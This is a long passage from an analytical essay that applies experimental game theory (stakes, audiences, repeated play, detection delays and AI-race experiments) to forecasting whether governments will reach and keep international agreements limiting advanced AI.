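Cooperation rates and minimum demands depend much more on the rule. Five officials who would insist on at least 15, 25, 30, 35 and 50 out of 100 have an average demand of 31, the same as the elites LeVeck and colleagues studied. An offer of 43, the elites' average offer, satisfies four of the five and passes by majority. If each official can block, the offer fails, because the government's minimum is 50, the demand of its most insistent member. Giving another ministry a veto can raise that minimum but never lower it, so experiments on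 individuals will tend to understate how often a government with many vetoes rejects an agreement, even if they measure every official correctly.

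## High stakes and watching audiences

A defence minister who would veto an uneven treaty on fishing might accept equally uneven terms if refusing them risked a war. Few people in laboratory games have that much to lose. Even the $100 that LeVeck and colleagues' elites divided was a small sum to most of them, and they chose in private. Governments that negotiate over security usually face both high stakes and an audience, and it isn't clear whether either makes them more or less likely to defect.

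### Turning down a year's income

Researchers can afford large stakes where wages are low. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) had 458 people in eight Indian villages play one ultimatum game each, for a prize of 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* puts the largest prize at about $410, slightly more than a year's average income in the area.

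Proposers rarely make very low offers, which makes it hard to learn whether responders would refuse one. The experimenters therefore told proposers that the rational choice was to offer the smallest possible amount, and 88% of offers were below 30% of the prize. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2017) gives the rejection rates for one version of the experiment, the "no wealth" treatment.

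| Prize in rupees | Prize in hours of pay | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 46% |
| 200 | 16 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 160 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | 0% |

Refusals became rarer even though proposers offered smaller shares of the larger prizes. Across the whole experiment, one responder in 24 refused at the top stake, according to an unsigned blog post, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). With so few games, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. People still cared about fairness at 2,000 rupees. Responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers at that stake, even though 20% of the prize was worth 32 hours' pay.

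The model of inequality aversion that Dannenberg and colleagues used does not predict that refusals fall as the prize grows. In that model, someone who demands 25% of $10 also demands 25% of a year's income. A model by the economist Matthew Rabin fits better because it caps the satisfaction people get from fairness but not from money. In the simplest version, a responder gets a fixed satisfaction F from punishing a stingy proposer, and rejects a share s of a prize M only if sM < F. The smallest acceptable share is then F/M. Someone for whom F is worth 10 rupees would insist on at least half of 20 rupees but accept as little as 0.5% of 2,000. The villagers' refusals fell much more slowly than this version predicts, so the value they put on fairness seems to have grown with the prize, though less than proportionally.

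Smaller increases in the prize also reduced rejections. In a Slovak experiment by Slonim and Roth, the prize ranged from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages and each person played ten times. Players rejected 25.6% of offers below half the prize at the lowest stake and 13.6% at the highest. The difference appeared only as players gained experience, and a government deciding whether to accept limits on advanced AI may get no practice. However, the Indian villagers played only once, so a large enough prize seems to reduce rejections even among inexperienced players.

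Proposers react less to higher stakes. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 13 estimates from ultimatum games and found that raising the stakes changed the share offered by about 0.02 standard deviations, or almost nothing. In dictator games, where the other player can't refuse, higher stakes lowered giving slightly, by about 0.14 standard deviations. A proposer who could lose a large prize to a refusal has a reason not to offer a smaller share. However, the typical high stake in those ultimatum games was only $100, and the meta-analysis did not examine responders.

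Higher stakes may not produce more agreements, even if offers hold steady and refusals fall. Goldreich and Pomorski, whose work Karagözoğlu and Urhan summarise, studied 1,246 online poker tournaments with an average prize pool of about $80,000. Once nine or fewer players remained, any of them could propose dividing the money instead of playing on. The players reached a deal in 31% of tournaments, and in another 34% someone proposed a deal but the talks failed. The size of the pool made little difference.

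When poker players fail to agree on a deal, they go back to playing for the same money, whereas a rejected offer in an ultimatum game leaves both sides with nothing. An AI agreement could resemble either case, depending on what governments expect to happen without it. If both expect a disaster, the Indian result suggests that they will accept terms they dislike. A government that expects to win the race is more like a poker player with a large stack of chips, and the importance of AI gives it no particular reason to settle.

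### Splitting or stealing a jackpot

Larger prizes could make people more willing to accept a poor deal and to cheat on a good one. The best evidence on cheating comes from *Golden Balls*, the British game show that Burton-Chellew and West also studied. In the final, two contestants talk and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the jackpot. If only one steals, that person takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

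*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed 574 finalists' choices. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the largest was £100,150, nearly five years of median British pay. Overall, 53% split. The share was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45% for larger sums, with no clear further decline above £1,500, or just under four weeks' median pay.

Burton-Chellew and West found that cooperation declined as stakes rose, in both absolute and relative terms, which agrees with the overall pattern. Extending a steady decline to the stakes of AI diplomacy would predict near-certain defection, but the plateau in cooperation suggests that a jackpot of £50,000 reduces it no more than one of £2,000. On the American show *Friend or Foe*, cooperation did not vary with prizes between $200 and $16,000. The plateau is therefore the safer reading within the range of money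 that anyone has tested.

Van den Assem and colleagues attribute the high cooperation over the smallest jackpots to what they call "big peanuts". A few hundred pounds is a lot to win in a laboratory, but contestants who had hoped for tens of thousands may have thought it too little to be worth looking greedy on television. In the early episodes, doubling the largest jackpot that contestants could have reached raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points, with the actual jackpot held constant. The effect faded in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had watched the show and knew what a normal jackpot was.

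*Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) also found that comparison with other stakes mattered. Residents of suburban Tokyo played prisoner's dilemmas in which they could give a partner 300, 800 or 1,500 yen, which the experimenters doubled. Each person faced all three amounts, and cooperation dropped sharply as the amount rose. It dropped even among people who already knew their partner had cooperated, so fear of exploitation can't be the whole explanation. Yamagishi and colleagues think many people cooperate to have a clear conscience when it costs them little.

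The same residents also played a single game with 1,000 yen, which helps show how much cooperation reveals about a person when it costs little money.

| Behaviour in the single game | Cooperation at 300 yen | Cooperation at 1,500 yen |
|---|---|---|
| Gave everything (40 people) | 90% | 82.5% |
| Gave nothing (151 people) | 71.5% | 24.5% |

The generous group was only about 1.3 times as likely to cooperate as the selfish one at 300 yen, but about 3.4 times as likely at 1,500 yen. If governments behave at all similarly, an agreement to share reports of AI accidents should barely raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that the same governments will honour a limit on computing power. A government gives much better evidence when it keeps a promise that reduces its lead.

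About half the finalists in *Golden Balls* explicitly promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others. If that gap held for contestants in general, those who split were nearly twice as likely to have promised as those who stole. Yet finalists who heard a promise were no more likely to split than those who did not. Finalists were about 21 points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show. The two analyses of the show disagree about whether contestants punished lying. Burton-Chellew and West found that they punished one type of lie, whereas van den Assem and colleagues found no punishment of liars.

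The show leaves out the main defensive reason for an arms race. If one contestant steals, the other gets nothing whether they split or steal, so stealing offers no protection. But a state that holds back while its rival races may end up much worse off than if both had raced. Setting aside inspections and future dealings, which the contestants lacked, this difference should make governments less cooperative than the contestants.

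### Money and survival

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 1,000 leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. A catastrophe changes only some payoffs, so it can turn the dilemma into a different game, as the harm from losing control does in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game changes if racing by either side or both exposes both to a possible disaster, with an expected loss of 4 each. Mutual restraint still gives each side 3, but racing against a restrained rival now gives 5 − 4 = 1, so the game has become a stag hunt. A government then does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one-third. If a state that holds back while its rival races also loses its independence, which lowers its payoff by a further 7, that chance must be more than 80%.

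| Change to the prisoner's dilemma | When restraint pays |
|---|---|
| Every payoff multiplied by 1,000 | Never |
| Racing by either side costs both 4 on average | Confidence in the rival above 33% |
| The same, and being left behind costs a further 7 | Confidence in the rival above 80% |

Fear of a disaster that would strike everyone favours restraint, while fear of defeat favours racing. When a president calls AI a matter of national survival, a forecaster has to find out which of these fears the president means. In *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of six decades of social dilemma experiments, cooperation was higher where the players' interests conflicted less. A danger that both sides recognise reduces that conflict, but a larger prize doesn't.

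Survival also differs from money in who bears the loss. A villager who rejects an offer gives up money they might have taken home, a contestant who splits risks only their own winnings, and nobody leaves poorer than they arrived. An official risks the lives of people who had no say in the decision, which could make the official more cautious, or more ruthless towards foreigners for the sake of citizens.

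A player who loses money in one game can win it back in the next, and someone who plays often can rely on averages. A bank offered 100 independent gambles, each with a 99% chance of gaining £1 million and a 1% chance of losing £10 million, should take them all if it can absorb the losses, since it can expect to finish about £89 million ahead. If the 1% outcome is instead the destruction of the country, a government that takes all 100 gambles has a 37% chance of surviving, and no later gain can make up for the loss. Governments also cannot learn from their own losses in such gambles, because they do not survive them.

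Yamagishi and colleagues warn against applying their result to cases where human lives are at stake. They imagine people who can pay a small sum to save a mouse, a larger sum to save a dog, and a still larger sum to save a person, and they doubt that many would save the mouse but let the person die. If they are right, officials who would cheat over tariffs might still refuse to risk a catastrophe, and the tendency to cooperate only when it requires little sacrifice could disappear or reverse.

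No ethical experiment can show how people choose after months of fear, with millions of lives depending on them. An experimenter can't threaten participants with death or give them real power over whether strangers survive. Even the Indian study led the blog's author to ask whether researchers should offer poor villagers a year's income knowing that some would probably lose it. Experimenters can make everyone forfeit their money if a group misses a shared target, but that only tests whether people understand a common danger. People in historical crises felt real fear, but no recorded crisis ended with the worst happening to everyone.

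### Who is watching

People who expect to meet the other player again, or to need help from a bystander, have a reason to be seen cooperating, while those who expect to face further demands have a reason not to look weak. Van den Assem and colleagues note that contestants on television might want to avoid looking like a "jerk" or, equally, like a "sucker". Most of the research they cite finds that people behave more considerately when others watch, but some finds the opposite. One explanation they mention is that the effect depends on what the audience expects and whether it can punish.

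The answer may therefore differ for each of a government's audiences. An ally deciding whether to share chip-making equipment would value a record of keeping agreements. A rival deciding whether to ask for a further concession would notice that the last one came easily. Voters could want their government to keep agreements or to resist concessions, depending on whether they fear the technology or the rival more.

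*Standing United or Falling Divided?* (Van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) studied a game show in which three contestants had to agree on who would get which of three unequal shares of a large sum. Contestants who publicly announced that they would not back down did well compared with the other two, but they took home no more in absolute terms, and the others took home less. Contestants chose whether to make these announcements, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't may explain the results.

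That strategy achieves nothing for a player who wants money, but a government with the security utility in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* counts a rival's capability as a loss, so it gains from harming the other side. Such a government could rationally take a public position that a contestant would regret. On the same show, contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares and made fewer concessions. The country that had built the leading models might likewise feel entitled to a larger share of the permitted computing power and be the hardest to move.

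### Playing for people who can vote you out

Unlike a person playing for themselves, a representative who is generous gives away other people's money and may lose their job for it. This pressure is different from that of deciding as a group, because a representative may decide alone and answer for the result afterwards.

The Max Planck Society's *Voters prefer to be represented by extortioners* describes an experiment by Manfred Milinski, Jochem Marotzke and others that modelled climate talks. Groups elected representatives, who together had to raise enough money to reach a target, or nobody would get anything. Voters could re-elect their representative or choose another after each game, and they favoured selfish ones. Many sets of representatives still reached the target, because the fair ones paid more to cover what the selfish ones withheld.

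A made-up example shows why voters might like this. Six representatives have 40 each and must raise 120 together. If they split this equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If two of them refuse to pay more than 10, the other four have to pay 25 each, so the two stubborn representatives keep 30 and the four fair ones keep 15. If the fair ones refuse to pay more than 20, the total is only 100 and everyone gets nothing. Voters therefore have a good reason to elect someone stubborn, as long as enough of the other countries send someone fair.

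The same voter could do badly in AI diplomacy, where two or three governments matter most. If both sides elect stubborn negotiators, no one is left to compensate for them. Emissions add up, so fair countries can also offset a polluter by cutting their own further. But a country that already trains no AI models can't cut back any more, and if one reckless training run is enough to cause a disaster, restraint elsewhere does not prevent it.

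These results support a forecast of tougher bargaining more than one of cheating. Selfish representatives wanted the agreement to succeed and others to pay for it. An autocrat doesn't face re-election but may have to satisfy a party leadership or a security service, and no experiment with ordinary voters measures what those groups reward. Even in a democracy, officials respond to the audience they imagine, and the surveys by Kertzer and colleagues showed that this audience can differ from the real one.

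### Audience costs

Leaders who back down from a public commitment may lose votes, allies or authority. Political scientists call these losses audience costs, an idea James Fearon developed in the 1990s to explain how a threat in a crisis can become believable. Audience costs could also make a promise to comply with an AI agreement believable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, without either catastrophe, a government gains 2 by cheating on a rival who complies, so it complies if it expects to lose more than 2 in audience costs. One-shot anonymous games remove this mechanism by design, since no constituents are watching, nobody can tell who broke a promise and the players never meet again. Their cooperation rates therefore don't measure how strong audience costs are.

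However, an audience can punish a breach only if it finds out. If a covert training run has only a 20% chance of coming to light, the penalty on discovery has to exceed 10 to deter it, five times the penalty needed for an open breach. Audience costs should therefore discourage a government from walking out of an agreement far more than from secretly violating it. They can also discourage a government from signing at all if it has made a conflicting promise. A president who has vowed never to admit foreign inspectors, for example, will incur these costs by signing an agreement that requires them.

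### How far to move the forecast

Suppose a forecaster uses small-stakes experiments to estimate a 40% chance that a government will refuse an AI agreement because of unfair terms. In India, the odds of rejection fell by a factor of about 3.5 between the 20-rupee and 2,000-rupee games. In Slovakia, they fell by a factor of about 2 for offers of less than half the money. If both governments clearly believe that failure to agree would be a disaster for them, halving the odds seems defensible, which lowers the probability to 25%. If one of them expects to win the race, the forecaster should leave the estimate at 40%.

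Accountability to a domestic audience has the opposite effect, making refusal more likely, but the evidence for this is thinner. The experiment with elected representatives probably justifies raising the odds of refusal by at most a quarter, which would bring its probability from 25% back up to about 29%. Even that increase would be a mistake for a negotiator whose constituents are demonstrably more worried about AI than about the rival.

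The size of the stakes alone should hardly change an estimate of how likely cheating is. On *Golden Balls*, cooperation fell as the prize grew, but only until the prize stopped seeming trivial, and no government considers advanced AI trivial. It is unknown whether a threat to national survival makes cheating more or less likely, and experiments with money can't show which. A forecaster has to judge that from evidence about which catastrophe the leaders fear.

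The effect of publicity depends on what a leader is deciding. If leaders have publicly staked their reputations on an agreement, forecasters should lower the chance that they openly abandon it, perhaps substantially, although these experiments don't measure by how much. Forecasters should lower the chance of a secret breach only to the extent that inspectors are likely to expose it. Publicity can make a leader more or less likely to sign, so a forecaster who doesn't know what the leader's main audience wants should not adjust for it.

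## Long relationships and repeated play

The contestants on *Golden Balls* chose once and did not play each other again. Two governments that agree to limit advanced AI will still be dealing with each other next year, so each can punish the other later for cheating now. Whether the threat of punishment deters cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one, adjusted for the chance that there is a next round. If a government cares about next year 95% as much as this year and sees an 80% chance that the relationship will last that long, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

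### When the threat of punishment is enough

The harshest response to cheating is a strategy that game theorists call Grim: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. Against a player who uses Grim, cooperating earns R in every round. The next round's R is worth δR today and the one after that δ²R, so the total is R/(1 − δ). Cheating earns T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

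R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above (5, 3 and 1), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who gives the next round less than half the weight of the current one does better by cheating.

That calculation lets the victim retaliate in the very next round, but a covert training run might go unnoticed for longer. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheater earns T in each of them and P only afterwards, for a total of T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ). Comparing this with R/(1 − δ) gives

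δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the threshold is still 0.5, but δ^k must reach it instead of δ. When k is four, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84.

Inspectors might also discover a breach by chance. If the victim has a probability q of finding out in each round, and then retaliates permanently, cooperation requires δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)]. With q at 25%, a cheater gains for four rounds on average, and δ must be at least 0.80.

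A round ends when each side has learned what the other did and can react. For two governments, a round could be the time between inspections, a budget year, or the months it takes to train a new model. The choice matters less than how much weight a government gives to the time after retaliation begins. The table assumes the same payoffs, spread evenly over time.

| Weight on next year relative to this year | Longest delay before retaliation at which complying still pays |
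|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 years |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years |
| 0.8 | 3.1 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year |

If the gains from cheating compound, as they might with AI that speeds up AI research, all these delays become shorter.

### What players do when the game may continue

In most experiments on long relationships, a computer decides at random after each round whether the game continues, and the probability of continuing serves as the discount factor. When a game ends, each player starts another with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 players from 15 papers. The table gives their estimates of how often players cooperate in the first round with a new partner, for one set of payoffs.

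| Partner | 10.5% chance of another round | 89.5% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% |

A longer horizon raised cooperation by about 13 percentage points among beginners and by about 61 points among players on their fifteenth partner. Players cooperated less when they stood to gain more by cheating or lose more by cooperating with a partner who cheated.

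By the seventh partner, players cooperated 14% of the time in games below the threshold and 49% of the time in games that met it. Even where cooperation could have lasted, they still defected about half the time.

One reason is that the threshold assumes the other side will start by cooperating. Suppose δ is 0.75 and A expects B either to play Grim or to defect in every round. If B plays Grim, A earns 12 in total by playing Grim and 8 by always defecting. If B always defects, A earns 3 by playing Grim and 4 by always defecting. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which A should cooperate only if the chance that B plays Grim is above 20%. That figure depends heavily on the discount factor.

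| Discount factor | Confidence in the other side at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Slow detection also raises the confidence A needs in B. If the discount factor is 0.9 and cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, cooperation can still last, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.84. But A now has to be about 36% sure that B will cooperate, instead of 6%, because a cooperator who meets a cheat keeps losing for four rounds.

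Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, note that controlled experiments have validated this kind of measure for two-player games. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, players with their seventh partner cooperated 56% of the time where the required confidence was 50% or less, and 16% of the time where it was higher. Even then, cooperation was high only where conditions were very favourable. In two games with the same 87.5% chance of another round, 86% of players cooperated in one and only about a third in the other, where a player who cooperated alone lost far more. So even if an AI agreement could sustain itself, a forecaster cannot assume that it will.

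Conversation can supply some of the missing confidence. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Most played against the chatbot GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. A single chat before the first round raised cooperation with the chatbot from 49% to 84%. They took their design from Dvorak and Fehrler, who had found an increase of 53 percentage points between people. The effect may be smaller between governments, because they already talk to each other and a diplomat's assurance may be less credible than a student's.

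Experience with other partners also carries over. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that a player whose last partner opened by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next one. In *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2021) found that the length of a player's early games, which was set by chance, substantially affected how much the player cooperated later. A government whose last arms control treaty collapsed early might similarly draw the wrong lesson.

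When players can see each other's choices, most use one of three simple strategies. They always defect, play Grim (cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round), or play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). These strategies accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies. In an experiment that asked players to choose a strategy in advance, the share who chose to always defect fell from 53% to 14% as the chance of another round rose from 50% to 90%.

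People can choose the same strategy while holding different beliefs about what others will do. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked 394 students to choose strategies and to say which strategies they expected others to choose. One student might always defect because she thinks others choose at random, and another because she expects them to defect. With experience, students became more likely to reason about how others would respond to the game and less likely to treat others' choices as random. Likewise, a government's record of defection doesn't show whether it defected to gain an advantage or because it expected its rival to cheat.

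Generosity explains little of this behaviour. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, risk aversion or gender has a systematic effect on cooperation in repeated games where cooperation can last. People who give more in dictator games cooperate more in repeated games only where the threshold is not met. In one experiment by Reuben and Suetens, players chose separately what to do if the current round was the last and if it was not. They cooperated more when the round was not the last, which suggests that they did so to keep the other player cooperating.

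Relationships in laboratory games are short. The average game in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data lasted about three rounds. When Romero and Rosokha (2017) ran games with a 95% chance of continuing after each round, which last 20 rounds on average, cooperation fell between the first round and the last. High cooperation in the first year of an AI agreement may therefore be a poor predictor of cooperation in the tenth.

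### Slow and unreliable information

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) varied only how fast players could react. Pairs of students played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma. In one version they made a single choice, in another they chose eight times, and in a third they could switch at any moment and immediately saw when the other player switched. Once the students had some practice, mutual cooperation was essentially zero with one choice, about 30% with eight, and close to 80% in continuous play. In further sessions with between two and 60 choices, cooperation rose almost linearly as the time between choices shrank.

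The result is striking because everyone knew when the game would end. In theory, players should defect in the last round, and therefore also in the one before it, since cooperating there can't prevent the final defection, and so on back to the start. This reasoning is much weaker when players can react quickly, because defecting too late loses them only a moment's earnings, while defecting too early can lose them most of a minute of cooperation.

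Friedman and Oprea's players saw every switch perfectly, which inspectors can't guarantee. In *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014), 248 students saw only a noisy signal that was more likely to rise if both players cooperated. Some saw it continuously and others in batches every 15 seconds. Batching lowered cooperation by about 10 points, although it can help in theory because players can review many signals together and punish only a clearly suspicious pattern. Letting players exchange their plans raised cooperation by about 11 points. Slowing the game from 0.15 seconds to one second a period made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring because diplomacy moves much more slowly.

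Noise alone has less consistent effects. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation fell as signals became noisier in an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, but that earnings were no lower under imperfect monitoring in two other experiments. In *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero found less cooperation when payoffs were noisy, apparently because players misjudged each other's actions.

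Players respond to noise by becoming more forgiving. They wait for two or three bad signals before retaliating, or resume cooperation after a while. The more elaborate forgiving strategies made up 51% of play when monitoring was imperfect and about 15% when it was perfect. Forgiveness would help an AI agreement survive false accusations. If inspectors have a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing each of two compliant governments, and any accusation ends cooperation for good, the agreement has only a 36% chance of lasting ten years. But a government that waits for a second bad report before reacting also gives its rival longer to benefit from cheating.

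### Leaders who leave and punishments that hurt both sides

A state may expect to exist for centuries, but the leader who decides to cheat may not expect to be in office when the breach is discovered. A leader who cares only about their own time in power, and has a 20% chance of losing it each year, values next year's payoffs at no more than 0.8 times this year's. According to the first table in this section, such a leader gains from a breach that stays hidden for more than about three years. A leader's final term has a fixed end date, and in laboratory games with a known last round, cooperation usually collapses as that round approaches.

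Leadership turnover can also make agreements easier to repair. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith 2005) models states that punish a leader who cheated by refusing to cooperate until that leader is gone. Voters or a party leadership then have a reason to remove the cheat, because cooperation can resume under a successor. The threat of removal should deter a leader whose position depends on good relations with the rival, but it does little to deter one who is about to retire. This is a formal model, so testing how well it fits would require records of real treaties.

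Carrying out the threat behind the threshold also hurts the victim. A victim who plays Grim gets 1 instead of 3 in each future round, although both sides would do better by resuming cooperation. If the cheater expects the victim to relent, the threat is a much weaker deterrent. Anwar and Georgalos found that players almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. If a victim retaliates with a probability of 50% in each round, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

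But retaliation doesn't have to last for ever. Two rounds of mutual defection followed by a return to cooperation are enough to deter a single breach if δ is above about 0.62. With AI, the obvious punishment is to resume racing, which can also hurt the victim of the breach. If racing exposes both sides to an expected loss of 4 from a disaster, as in the earlier example, the victim gets −3 from each round of mutual racing, compared with 3 from renewed restraint. Cutting off chips or market access would be less dangerous, although the exporter would lose sales.

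### A prize that ends the game

All these threats assume that the victim will still be able to retaliate. Suppose instead that cheating has a probability w of producing a decisive lead, which pays the cheater W in every later round and which the victim can never reverse. Otherwise, punishment follows as before. Cheating then gains, relative to complying,

(T − R) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [wW + (1 − w)P − R].

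The last bracket is what a cheater can expect to get in each later round minus what it would have got by complying. Caring more about the future favours cheating when this difference is positive and compliance when it is negative. With W at 10, the difference becomes positive when the chance of a decisive lead exceeds about 22%.

| Chance that cheating produces a decisive lead | Gain from cheating if δ is 0.5 | Gain from cheating if δ is 0.9 |
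|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | −7.9 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 8.3 |

A patient government is a safer partner than an impatient one in the first two rows, but a more dangerous one in the last. It must also consider that its rival is making the same calculation, which lowers the value of complying. Leaders who think the winner of a race might lose control of its own AI would put W much lower. If they think victory would be worth no more than 3 a round, the bracket cannot be positive, however likely a decisive lead is.

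McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found such a reversal in the laboratory. Pairs of UCLA students competed for 100 points a round. If both chose to settle, they split the points, but each spent 30 a round to stay armed. If either chose conflict, the computer picked a winner at random and the fight destroyed 30 points. In every later round, the winner received all 100 points without spending any on arms, and the loser received nothing.

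| Chance of another round | Expected earnings from settling | Expected earnings from conflict | Players who chose conflict | Pairs who settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Losers were eliminated and couldn't punish anyone, so a longer future only made the prize larger. Settlement was less common than individual choices to settle because one player could start a conflict alone.

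This game exaggerates the case for conflict in some ways. The 72 students made one choice for the whole relationship, so those who settled could not retaliate, renegotiate or attack later. The cost of staying armed also made peace expensive. If it had been 5 a round instead of 30, settling would have been the better choice at up to a 75% chance of another round, rather than only up to 33%. By the same logic, an AI agreement weakens the incentive to gamble on victory to the extent that it reduces what each side spends on keeping up with the other. *The Costs of Conflict* challenges another assumption, that fighting destroys the same amount however heavily armed the two sides are. If destruction grows with arms, cooperation becomes more likely.

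A reversal can also happen without anyone being eliminated. In Tingley's work on shifting bargaining power, the side that will be stronger later can't credibly promise not to use its strength. The side that expects to decline has more reason to fight now if it thinks the relationship will continue, because it would have to live with the worse terms. A government that leads in AI but expects its rival to overtake it could be in this position, even if neither expects a decisive victory.

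### Horizons are better evidence than cooperation rates

When there was little chance of another round, players cooperated 49% of the time with their first partner and 20% with their fifteenth, though the payoffs were the same. A forecaster using a rate from these experiments would have to choose between those figures even if governments behaved like students. The chance of another round affected cooperation in the same direction throughout.

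Much of the sceptics' case also doesn't apply to that direction, which recurs across 15 papers with different payoffs and instructions. It doesn't depend on people being kind to strangers, so it largely withstands Waltz's argument about competition. Dal Bó and Fréchette advise readers to trust comparisons between treatments more than results that depend on the exact probability of continuing. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) reach a compatible conclusion in their review. They find that theory describes well in which situations people cooperate but has trouble predicting which strategies they use in games without a fixed end.

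The size of the effect is much less certain. Governments will negotiate a first major agreement on advanced AI only once, so they are more like the beginners, for whom the effect was 13 points, than the players who had practised the same game with 14 other partners, for whom it was 61 points. Officials have experience of other treaties, but those had different payoffs and different ways to cheat.

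A longer horizon discourages cheating only if the victim of a breach can still respond. A forecaster should lower the probability of cheating when two governments expect to need each other for decades and neither expects a decisive lead. If a government thinks one hidden training run might give one side that lead, the long horizon is a reason to raise the probability.

The effect of faster detection is more likely to carry over from the laboratory, because it discourages cheating in both ordinary repeated dilemmas and races. It shortens the time a cheater can gain without being punished in a repeated dilemma, and in a race it leaves the cheater less time to build an irreversible lead. How fast detection must be depends on the technology. Inspections that reveal a breach within two years could sustain an agreement if AI capabilities change slowly, but they would come too late if a year of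 secret work were enough to win.

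## Games and simulations framed as an AI race

Players in a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma choose between two labelled options and hear nothing about technology or treaties. An experiment can instead cast them as companies racing to build a powerful technology, and an exercise can cast them as the governments of the United States and China. Both look more relevant to AI diplomacy, the second more so, but a realistic story can come with payoffs that no government faces, and a detailed exercise can be too slow and expensive to repeat often enough to measure anything.

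### What a realistic description changes

Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, tested how much a more concrete description changes an experiment's results. They reran three well-known survey experiments with new versions of the text, each with more than 4,000 respondents, varying whether the text called the situation hypothetical, whether it named real actors, and how much background it gave. In one experiment, respondents judged an immigration policy endorsed by a politician from their own party or the other one. In another, they judged trade deals in which the United States gained more or less than its partner. In the third, they said whether they would support a nuclear strike after reading how well a conventional strike would work.

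Calling the situation hypothetical made no difference, and naming the actors mostly made no difference either. The information about the strikes had about the same effect whether the target was Syria, Bolivia, an invented country called Malaguay or an unnamed one. But endorsements by Donald Trump or Joe Biden had a larger effect than endorsements by a made-up politician.

Extra background shrank the treatment effects but did not reverse them. In the trade experiment, relevant background shrank the effect significantly, but filler did not. Respondents who read longer versions remembered the treatment less well, which Brutger and colleagues think explains the smaller effects. An official reads an inspection report among hundreds of other documents, so an experiment that presents the report almost on its own probably exaggerates how much it would influence a government.

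These results are about treatment effects. A game's description can still change how much people cooperate, as the names "Community" and "Wall Street" did in Ross and Ward's experiment. Calling a game an AI race could therefore change how often people defect without changing how they respond to a rival's move. Brutger and colleagues' respondents also had no opponent and nothing to win or lose, so the study cannot show what happens when researchers make the payoffs more realistic as well as the description.

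### A technology race for small prizes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 randomly paired online participants. Each played a company in a race for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, and then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid a few points:

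- 1 each if both chose Safe;
- 2 each if both chose Unsafe;
- 2.4 to the Unsafe player and 0.6 to the Safe player if they chose differently.

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

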